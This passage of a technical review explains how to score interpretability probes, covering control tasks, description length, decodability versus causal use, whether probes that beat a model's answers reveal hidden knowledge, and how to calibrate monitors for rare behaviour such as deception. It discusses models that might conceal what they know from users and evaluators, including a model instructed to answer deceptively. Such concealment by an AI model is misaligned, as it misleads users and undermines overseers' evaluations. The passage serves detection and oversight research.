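Experiments in the same paper show that comparing such estimates can rank models wrongly. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, and from fastText, which gives every word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the label's entropy was 3.61 bits, and the probes left 0.23 bits of it unexplained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, they left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, as if BERT contained less information about part of speech. Under the paper's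 assumptions, BERT can't contain less, because a perfect probe could recover the word from BERT's activation and look up its fastText vector. BERT scored worse in Basque because its probe fell further short of its best possible loss.

The same problem affects a comparison between an activation probe and a text classifier. The difference between their log losses can be larger or smaller than the difference in information, because each loss includes its own unknown error. The difference in log loss shows which of the two predicts better after the training it received.

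### Control tasks

The usual reply to the information ceiling is that a good representation makes information easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang's control task, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checks whether the probe learned the task itself instead of extracting the information from the representation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Selectivity is their term for the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

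They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have got much of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points.

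Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher because it makes the identity of each word easier for the probe to read.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising which words are nouns is part of knowing a language. They are right to reject selectivity if the aim is to measure information. A control task is still useful for testing a claim about how the model organises information, and Barez and colleagues present it as a standard check in their November 2026 review.

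Safety probes usually label whole prompts, so the method has to be adapted for them. If every test prompt is new and its label is random, no probe can beat chance, and the control is uninformative. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as a prompt template or a source dataset. A probe that can learn random labels for templates could also have solved the real task by recognising templates.

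### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefine information instead. They give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains all the information in the original text because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who lacks the computing power to decrypt it.

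They first fix a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information is

(lowest expected log loss without the activation) − (lowest expected log loss with it)

where both minima are over that family. Predictors must be free to ignore the activation, which a logistic regression can do by setting its weights to zero. Without the activation, it does best by predicting the base rate, so the first term is H(Y).

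The calculation is the same for a linear probe, but if training found the best one, 0.48 bits is the amount of information that linear probes can extract, rather than a lower bound on a quantity that the text already determines. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, so a trained network's activations can contain more of it than the text or an untrained network's activations.

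The answer depends on the family of probes. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is present when they differ. A linear probe can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, so it extracts no information, while a probe with one hidden layer can extract the full bit. Both results are correct, so a report of "0.48 bits" has to name the kind of probe. Linear probes are a reasonable convention, though the model's own later layers aren't limited to linear operations.

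Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample can give a reliable estimate if the log-probabilities stay within some limit B. Their error bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ and includes the term 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases and 90% confidence, this term is 0.23 nats if no probability falls below 0.01. If probabilities can be as low as 10⁻¹⁵, it is 1.69 nats, more than twice the maximum information in a yes-or-no label.

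### Description length

A probe's final log loss doesn't show how much training data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. This is the probe's log loss on the label, measured in bits.

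Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so Alice would have to send him the weights as well. The online code avoids this:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training method and a random seed.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at 1 bit each for a yes-or-no label.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
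5. Both retrain on all the labels Bob now has, and they repeat steps 4 and 5 until Bob has every label.

The total is the code length. Here is an invented example with 800 labelled prompts and activations from two networks:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Trained network: bits per label | Total | Untrained network: bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
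| 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.50 | 200 |
| All | | | 340 | | 555 |

Suppose that probes trained on all 800 labels have the same loss on both networks, 0.28 bits per label. The code lengths still differ. At 0.28 bits each, encoding 800 labels would take 224 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the code length as the length of the probe's own description, which here is 116 bits for the trained network and 331 for the untrained one.

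*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes measuring the smallest number of labels needed to bring the loss down to a target. In the table, the trained network needs 100 labels to reach a target of 0.50 bits, and the untrained one needs 400. This measure is easier to explain than a code length, but someone has to choose the target.

### Random tags and random weights

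Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with a larger probe that had two hidden layers. The code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

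On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. When Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while the code was always shorter for the real tags. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, while code length was stable. A second kind of code, which directly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results.

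They then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. These are the results for layer 1 on four tasks, again with code lengths in thousands of bits:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random weights | Ratio of error rates | Code length, trained | Code length, random weights | Ratio of code lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 1.95 | 192 | 294 | 1.53 |
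| Named entities | 95.0% | 93.5% | 1.30 | 27 | 35 | 1.30 |
| Phrase types | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1.65 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.90 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.34 |

The part-of-speech probes differ in accuracy by only 2.1 points. But the probe on random weights made nearly twice as many errors as the other, and that ratio is larger than the ratio between their code lengths. Much of code length's apparent advantage here comes from comparing it with accuracies near 100% instead of with error rates. The results with random tags are stronger evidence for code length, because accuracy sometimes led to the wrong conclusion there.

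In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attribute much of the problem to the test data. They examined 17 datasets for this kind of probing and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. By their count, memorising repeated items could solve 97% of the part-of-speech test set that Voita and Titov used for random tags, but only 3% of a set on relations between nouns.

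Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that a probe could have memorised. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell more with random weights than with trained ones. When dividing sentences into phrases, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with BERT and 25% with a randomly initialised copy. They argue that description length isn't strictly necessary, because ordinary accuracy was then enough to distinguish the two networks. Four of the other six datasets had few items that could be memorised.

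For safety probes, it makes sense to clean the test data first. Near-copies of training prompts raise the accuracy of a probe on random weights. They also reduce its code length, because a probe that has memorised a template predicts the next block better. Code length is still worth reporting when two networks give similar final scores on clean data, because it shows which network's probe needed fewer labels.

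### KL divergence as a test for represented probabilities

Some claims are about the model's uncertainty, for instance that it represents a 70% chance that a statement is true. Hard labels can't test this case by case. A few artificial tasks allow such a test because the input exactly determines the correct probabilities, called the posterior (the probabilities of a hidden quantity given the evidence).

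In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) trained small networks to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy signals. They then trained probes on the hidden layers to output the exact posterior, using KL divergence as the loss. A low divergence shows that the hidden layer contains enough information to compute the posterior. But the probe may be doing this computation, and Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that the network computed the posterior.

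Their counterexample is a copycat network, whose hidden layer copies the input. Suppose two equally noisy measurements are 3 and 5 in one case, and 2 and 6 in another. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise of known size, only the average matters, so both cases have the same posterior. A layer that represents only the posterior would respond identically to both. A copycat's layer would respond differently because it keeps the individual measurements, but a good probe could still calculate the posterior from them with a divergence near zero.

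Kalburge and Lengyel therefore added a second probe that tries to reconstruct the input. A layer passes their strict test only if the posterior is easy to recover and the input is not. In tasks with a single set of signals, the trained networks gave satisfactory posteriors but kept about as much of the input as the copycat. Networks that tracked a changing quantity discarded more of the input, but their posteriors were considerably worse than the copycat's.

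The strict test may be too demanding for language models, because the details they keep may be useful later. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, under which a linear probe must recover the posterior but the rest of the layer can contain any other information. Their networks didn't consistently meet that standard either. In one task, a linear probe could also recover the posterior from the copied input, so meeting the standard in that task showed little about the network.

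*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares the posterior with the model's own output, not a probe's. In one task, a small transformer is given part of a secret one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols and predicts the next match. If 15 matches are known, each of the five unused symbols has a posterior probability of 1/5. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, and each sequence uses a new one, so the model can't succeed by memorising them.

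The match to the exact posterior was very close. The average divergence was 0.00082 nats on new symbols and 0.00011 nats on a second task, which required tracking a hidden state that changes at random. The exact values are doubtful, because the paper also reports an average total variation distance of 0.018 on the second task, which by Pinsker's inequality implies an average divergence of at least 0.00065 nats.

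Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured entropy, but they also checked KL divergence because different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, a model that gives 0.3 where the correct probability is 0.7 has the right entropy but a KL divergence of 0.339 nats. They limit their claim about Bayesian inference to the function from input to output, and use separate experiments to study how the model computes that function.

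What a low divergence supports therefore depends on both distributions in the comparison:

| Prediction | Target | A low divergence supports the claim that | Further evidence must show that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's | Recorded labels | The activations contain extractable information about the labels | The probe reads the property and not something that accompanies it |
| Probe's | Model's output probabilities | The probe can predict the model's behaviour | The model's answers are correct |
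| Probe's | Exact posterior | The activations are enough to work out the posterior | The network did the work, not the probe |
| Model's | Exact posterior | The model's predictions are close to Bayesian on this task | The same holds on other tasks, or inside the model |

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior probability that a real response is deceptive, so most safety probes can support only the first two kinds of claim.

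### Decoding and use

Two models can be identical up to the layer a probe reads but differ in whether their later layers use the direction the probe has found. The probe gets the same activations and labels in both cases, so its accuracy, log loss, KL divergence and code length are also the same. Finding out which model uses the information requires an experiment that changes the model's internal processing, because no score of the probe's predictions can distinguish the two.

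Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on nested brackets of 20 types, such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must identify the most recent one that is still open, but it doesn't need to track depth, the number of open brackets. A linear probe still predicted depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values.

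When the researchers removed the probe's depth direction from the activations, accuracy on their harder versions of the task didn't fall. They then blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. The model needed that link, but apparently not the depth information the probe had found.

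In another test, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where the model attends, instead of from the activations. The share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, so the model may use some of the decodable information to direct its attention, even though removing it elsewhere does no harm. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because these tests removed 8 to 32 dimensions, and removing even 8 random dimensions from the activations cut accuracy by about 49 points.

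Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into 16,384 features and ranked these by how strongly the probe's weights align with them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%.

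Some of this difference comes from how the features were selected, since the shared features had to affect the answer to get onto both lists. The probe-only features also had a clear effect compared with random ones. So the experiment shows that a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its importance for the model, but it doesn't show that the truth probe picks up something irrelevant.

The gap also affects the choice of layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes could read this best at layer 8, but the model began to act on it only near layer 36. A researcher who chose the layer with the best probe score would have picked one where changing the representation had no effect on the output. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers won't carry over to other models.

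## Does a probe that beats the model's own answers show that the model knows more than it says?

Researchers can ask a language model whether a statement is true, or they can train a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. If the probe is right more often, it could be because the probe learned the task from its training labels, or because the model's cut-off between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. So the probe's higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model holds knowledge it doesn't report, though some conclude that it does. The question matters for safety because a model that hides what it knows could mislead its users and evaluators.

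### The 2023 comparison

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). For the model's answer, they took whichever option the model gave the higher probability. For the probe's answer, they trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations to separate correct question–answer pairs from incorrect ones. They also mixed the two by averaging their probabilities, with a weight chosen on 500 separate examples. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

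| Question set | Model's answers | Probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Mixing the model's answers with the probe's predictions beat using the probe alone in four of the six pairings of model and question set, so the answers contained some information that the probe had missed. Mixing them in should not have helped if the model knew everything the probe could read and merely reported it badly.

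Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In what they call confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the two do well on different questions. They use "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, but they don't claim that the model intends to deceive. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions.

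Calibration can explain only part of a difference in accuracy. Making every answer less confident doesn't change accuracy, because the preferred option stays the same, but correcting a general lean towards "true" can change it a lot. GPT-J's 50.4% on CREAK is about what a model would get on a balanced set by nearly always giving the same answer. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and warn that a better one might change the results substantially, especially on CREAK, which has the largest gap.

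They also point out that the probes learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs made its answers 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7% ahead on BoolQ. Labelled examples alone can therefore produce an advantage as large as some of those the probes showed in the study.

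### When the threshold is the problem

A more recent experiment shows how much the verdict can depend on the score. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit. The smallest model answered YES every time.

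| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after fitting one threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the model's log-odds for YES | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's probe was 89.8% accurate, 40 points more than the model's written answers, but its lead in AUROC was only 0.08. The model usually gave YES higher log-odds when the conclusion was valid, but the log-odds were above zero in all 1,200 cases. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures recovered most of the lost accuracy. Putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, at 81.4%. The largest model had a different problem, in that 113 of its written answers contained neither YES nor NO.

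Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of this "hidden" knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. The remaining gap is small but probably real. The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and its probe was right on about 52 of them. The probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was also wrong on about 30 cases that the model got right. In the smallest model, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, so it was partly detecting how plausible the conclusion sounded.

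Moving the threshold doesn't always help. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On newspaper segments, the probes typically had an AUROC of about 0.97, but the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an AUROC of only 0.24 after post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Both figures are converted from the paper's sensitivity measure. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, and moving the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

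This looks like stronger evidence that the model knew more than it said, but classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. A probe trained on the newspaper texts also did worse than chance on chat messages in the two Gemma 3 models, with an AUROC of about 0.37. So the activations contained useful cues for each kind of text, but apparently no general representation of who wrote it.

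Laubrock found a clearer gap between probes and models' answers for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes classified these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered badly before post-training and well after it. So a model that has not yet learned to answer questions can show a large gap without concealing anything.

### A fairer comparison

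To compare a probe with a model's answers, researchers should give both sides the same help:

1. Record the model's log-odds between the two answers instead of its written reply, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options.
2. Recalibrate the answers and the probe on the same labelled cases, for instance by Platt scaling.
3. Compare their log losses on new cases, and check whether a combination of the two beats the recalibrated answers alone.
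4. Count the cases in which both sides are at least 90% confident in opposite answers, and see which side is right.

The first step keeps chance errors from looking like concealment. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of one sampled answer from the model's success rate over many samples. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, a single sample has a 30% chance of being wrong, even if the model is hiding nothing. A correct prediction of 0.7 therefore has an expected Brier score of 0.21 when scored against single answers, but 0 when scored against the true success rate.

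Using several wordings of a fact also gives a better estimate of the model's confidence. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models on 7,731 facts, each phrased in five ways. Averaging confidence over the five versions cut the Brier score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.130 to 0.076. Part of the improvement may have come from averaging sometimes changing which answer was scored, but the calibration error also fell, from 0.086 to 0.048.

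The last step separates situations that look the same by accuracy. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 yes-or-no questions after recalibration:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Answer accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Disagreements | 300 | 110 |
| Disagreements in which the probe is right | 200 | 105 |
| Disagreements with both sides at least 90% confident | 5 | 45 |
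| Confident disagreements in which the probe is right | 3 | 43 |

Each probe beats its model's own answers by 10 points. Model X and its probe disagree mostly on uncertain questions, and each is often right. Model Y's probe is right in nearly every disagreement, including 43 in which the model is confidently wrong. Only Model Y's disagreements give much reason to suspect that the model has information it isn't reporting.

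Recalibration limits how many confident errors can appear. If the answers are calibrated, at most 10% of those with at least 90% confidence are wrong, so a model with 70% accuracy can have no more than about 50 such errors in 1,000 questions. If a model gave false answers on only one subject, recalibration would lower its confidence on every subject, which could hide the pattern. Researchers should therefore also examine disagreements between the probe and the model's answers subject by subject.

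A user who sees only the text doesn't see the recalibrated answer, so for that user the small Qwen3 model does say less than a probe can read from its activations. But a developer who can read the output probabilities can recover most of the missing information without a probe. A claim of hidden knowledge should state whether "says" refers to the text or to the probabilities behind it.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

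Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the correct option on 11 benchmarks. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Probe's gain, in points | Same option chosen | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Social Sciences (exam questions) | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% | 0.47 |
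| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% | 0.35 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% | 0.63 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% | 0.59 |

The gap also appears in newer models, but it depends heavily on the questions. On tests of factual knowledge, it was close to zero for both this model and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The gap between the probe and the model's answers is larger on arithmetic than on social sciences when measured by accuracy or agreement, but smaller when measured by KL divergence from the model's probabilities to the probe's. KL divergence also counts differences in confidence when the model and the probe choose the same option. If the model is certain of an option and the probe gives it a probability of 0.63, the divergence is 0.46, although nobody would call that hidden knowledge.

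"Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the stereotype questions. Across the two BBQ sets, Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. Park and colleagues suspect that the model overrides what it knows because it prefers to give a definite answer. The probes could also have done better because they were trained on the correct labels and learned how often "undetermined" is right. Adding a single fitted correction for that option to the model's own scores would help distinguish these explanations.

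The study of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 factual questions to compare probes with several scores based on the model's output. One of these output scores was the probability the model gave to "True" when shown a candidate answer. It beat the other output scores in every setting and is the main reason Llama's gap was only 14%. The gap would have been larger if the study had used only the probability of generating each answer.

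Some of their cases are hard to explain by a bad threshold. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. But a probe can rank answers perfectly and still give them the wrong probabilities. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being correct. The probe ranked the two correct answers first, but gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both.

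### Which requirements for belief can a score test?

Even if a probe beats the model's own answers in a fair comparison, that may not show that the model believes what the probe reads. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four requirements for belief. A probe's score is mainly evidence of accuracy.

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who proposed these requirements, expect a representation that expresses degrees of belief to do well under a strictly proper rule on questions where the model should have true beliefs. But such questions have settled answers, and on settled questions truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A probe for any of these properties would get the same score as a probe for truth.

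Coherence requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The Brier score can detect some failures of coherence. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation. The two squared errors add up to 0.29 if the statement is true and 0.89 if it is false. Lowering both probabilities by 0.15, so that they add up to 1, reduces these totals to 0.245 and 0.845. For any incoherent pair, the same kind of correction gives a lower total error whether the statement is true or false. Researchers can also check the sum directly, without knowing which statements are true.

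Researchers can test whether a probe works across subjects by training it on some subjects and scoring it on others with any proper scoring rule. However, no score can show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

A probe can also detect one property very accurately and be useless for predicting another. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that probes detected corrupted context in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly but gave no information about whether the model's final answer was correct.

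### Changes of wording

Tests on negated statements have exposed failures of both coherence and accuracy in probes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a truth probe whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% once the data included negated statements, even after some training on other negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. These probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, as would happen if adding "not" to a statement left its score unchanged. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

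These failures could come from the probes or from the activations. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on each altered version of the statements. They tested ten models with negation, typos, unusual word order, and translation into French and Spanish. Negation barely affected the retrained non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the earlier failures came from what the probes had learned and not from information missing from the activations.

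Most of the other changes did reduce what the probes could extract. Haller and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of the model's average log loss per token, to measure how unfamiliar each version was. On simple true-or-false statements, Llama's own judgements and both kinds of probe started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, and all declined as perplexity rose. The model's judgements declined faster, with a standardised slope of −0.64 against −0.43 for linear probes. Unfamiliar wording can therefore widen the gap between the probe and the model's answers even as the probe gets worse.

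Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did. A larger model didn't necessarily help, since the non-linear probes declined most steeply on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Some of the changes, such as heavy punctuation noise, are unlikely in ordinary use, so the size of the decline may differ in real conversations. But the decline was about as steep on exam questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama had answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer to one version of a question is weak evidence that a probe could read the same fact from another version.

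## How should a probe be scored when the behaviour is rare?

A probe for a rare behaviour such as deception can have accuracy close to 100% and still be less accurate than a monitor that never goes off. Tornado forecasts had the same problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

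### Finley's tornadoes

Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of cases, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from easy forecasts of "no tornado". Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that accuracy would even have risen, to 97.4%, if Finley had dropped about half of the tornado forecasts at random.

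Critics soon proposed other measures:

- Gilbert's "ratio of verification" leaves out the correct forecasts of "no tornado": 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.
- Gilbert's "ratio of success" also removes the hits expected by luck, which are 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8. This gives (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216.
- The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate: 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.
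- The Heidke skill score compares accuracy with chance. Random forecasts with the same totals would have been right 94.7% of the time, and Finley closed 0.355 of the gap between that and 100%. The score bears the name of a 1926 author, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had published it in 1888.

Machine-learning papers use three of these under other names: the Jaccard index (Gilbert's first ratio), Youden's J (Peirce's score) and Cohen's kappa (Heidke's).

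Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero on all four measures. Finley's scores differ because the measures penalise false alarms differently. Under Peirce's score, each hit adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much as a false alarm. Doubling Finley's false alarms would have lowered his Peirce score only from 0.523 to 0.497, but would have lowered Gilbert's first ratio from 0.228 to 0.144.

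Comparing the harm done by each kind of error gives a more direct answer. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley avoided 28 misses but raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were worth having if a miss was more than 72/28 = 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Forecasting a tornado every time would have been better still if a miss was more than 2,680/23 = 117 times as bad. Murphy quotes Nichols, who had already argued in an 1890 paper that a more important event justifies a warning at a lower probability. But according to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service, General William Hazen of the Signal Corps ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would do more harm than the tornado itself.

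### How many alarms are real?

Finley's data also show how easily people misread a measure when events are rare. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false alarms. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a tornado forecast when a tornado occurred by the odds of one when none did, is about 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, misreads this as meaning that a tornado forecast was 45 times as likely to be a hit as a false alarm.

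The same confusion can make a monitor look much more precise than it is. Suppose one catches 95% of real cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a real case. A million conversations then include 100 real cases and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 95 of the real cases and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so its precision is

95/(95 + 9,999) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%

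On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 99%. With π for the base rate, the general formula is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

At this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its current value, for half of the alarms to be real.

The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. Reviewers would read about 1% of all conversations and find 95% of the real cases, with one real case for every 106 conversations they read. By the same reasoning as for Finley, this is better than no monitor if a miss is more than 9,999/95 ≈ 105 times as bad as a needless review. But low precision does rule out some responses, such as suspending every flagged account, which would punish about 105 innocent users for each guilty one.

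### Correcting the probabilities

Because real cases are rare, researchers often train probes on balanced data. A probe that is calibrated on such data will give probabilities that are far too high in use, but the correction is simple. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the property is present, given the activation h, are

[f(h | present)/f(h | absent)] × [share present/share absent]

where f is the probability density of the activation among cases of each kind. A change in the base rate affects only the second factor. If r was the share of positive cases in training and π is the share in use, the corrected log-odds are

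z′ = z + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(r/(1 − r))

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data reports 0.99 when the real base rate is 0.1%. The log-odds of its output are ln 99 = 4.60. The middle term is ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91, and the last term is zero because r is 0.5. So z′ is −2.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. The probe would have to report 0.999 for the corrected probability to reach one half.

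The correction adds the same constant to every score, so for a logistic probe it changes only the bias term b and doesn't affect the AUROC. A developer can also move the threshold instead of correcting the outputs. If reviewers should see every conversation with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, the threshold on the uncorrected outputs is 0.91.

This assumes that only the mix of positive and negative cases changes between training and use, and that the activations for each kind of case have the same distribution in both. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, state the equivalent condition for weather forecasts: the sampled events must be representative of all events of interest, and the sampled non-events must be representative of all non-events. The true-positive and false-positive rates then don't depend on how many of each are in the sample, just as the chance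 that a medical test detects a disease doesn't depend on how many people have it. But if forecasters test a rain forecast only in winter, both the amount of rain and the difficulty of predicting it may differ from the rest of the year.

Probe datasets can easily violate the condition. For instance, McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations whose stakes were ambiguous, which are common in real traffic. Suppose half of harmful cases get a score of 0.99. If the probe is calibrated on balanced data, about 0.5% of harmless test cases get that score too. Suppose also that 2% of real harmless traffic consists of lookalikes missing from the test set, such as homework on computer security, and that these score 0.99 as well. The correct probability at a base rate of 0.1% is then about 0.02 instead of 0.09. No adjustment for the base rate can fix this, because a score of 0.99 is weaker evidence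 of harm in real traffic than it was in the test.

### Errors near zero

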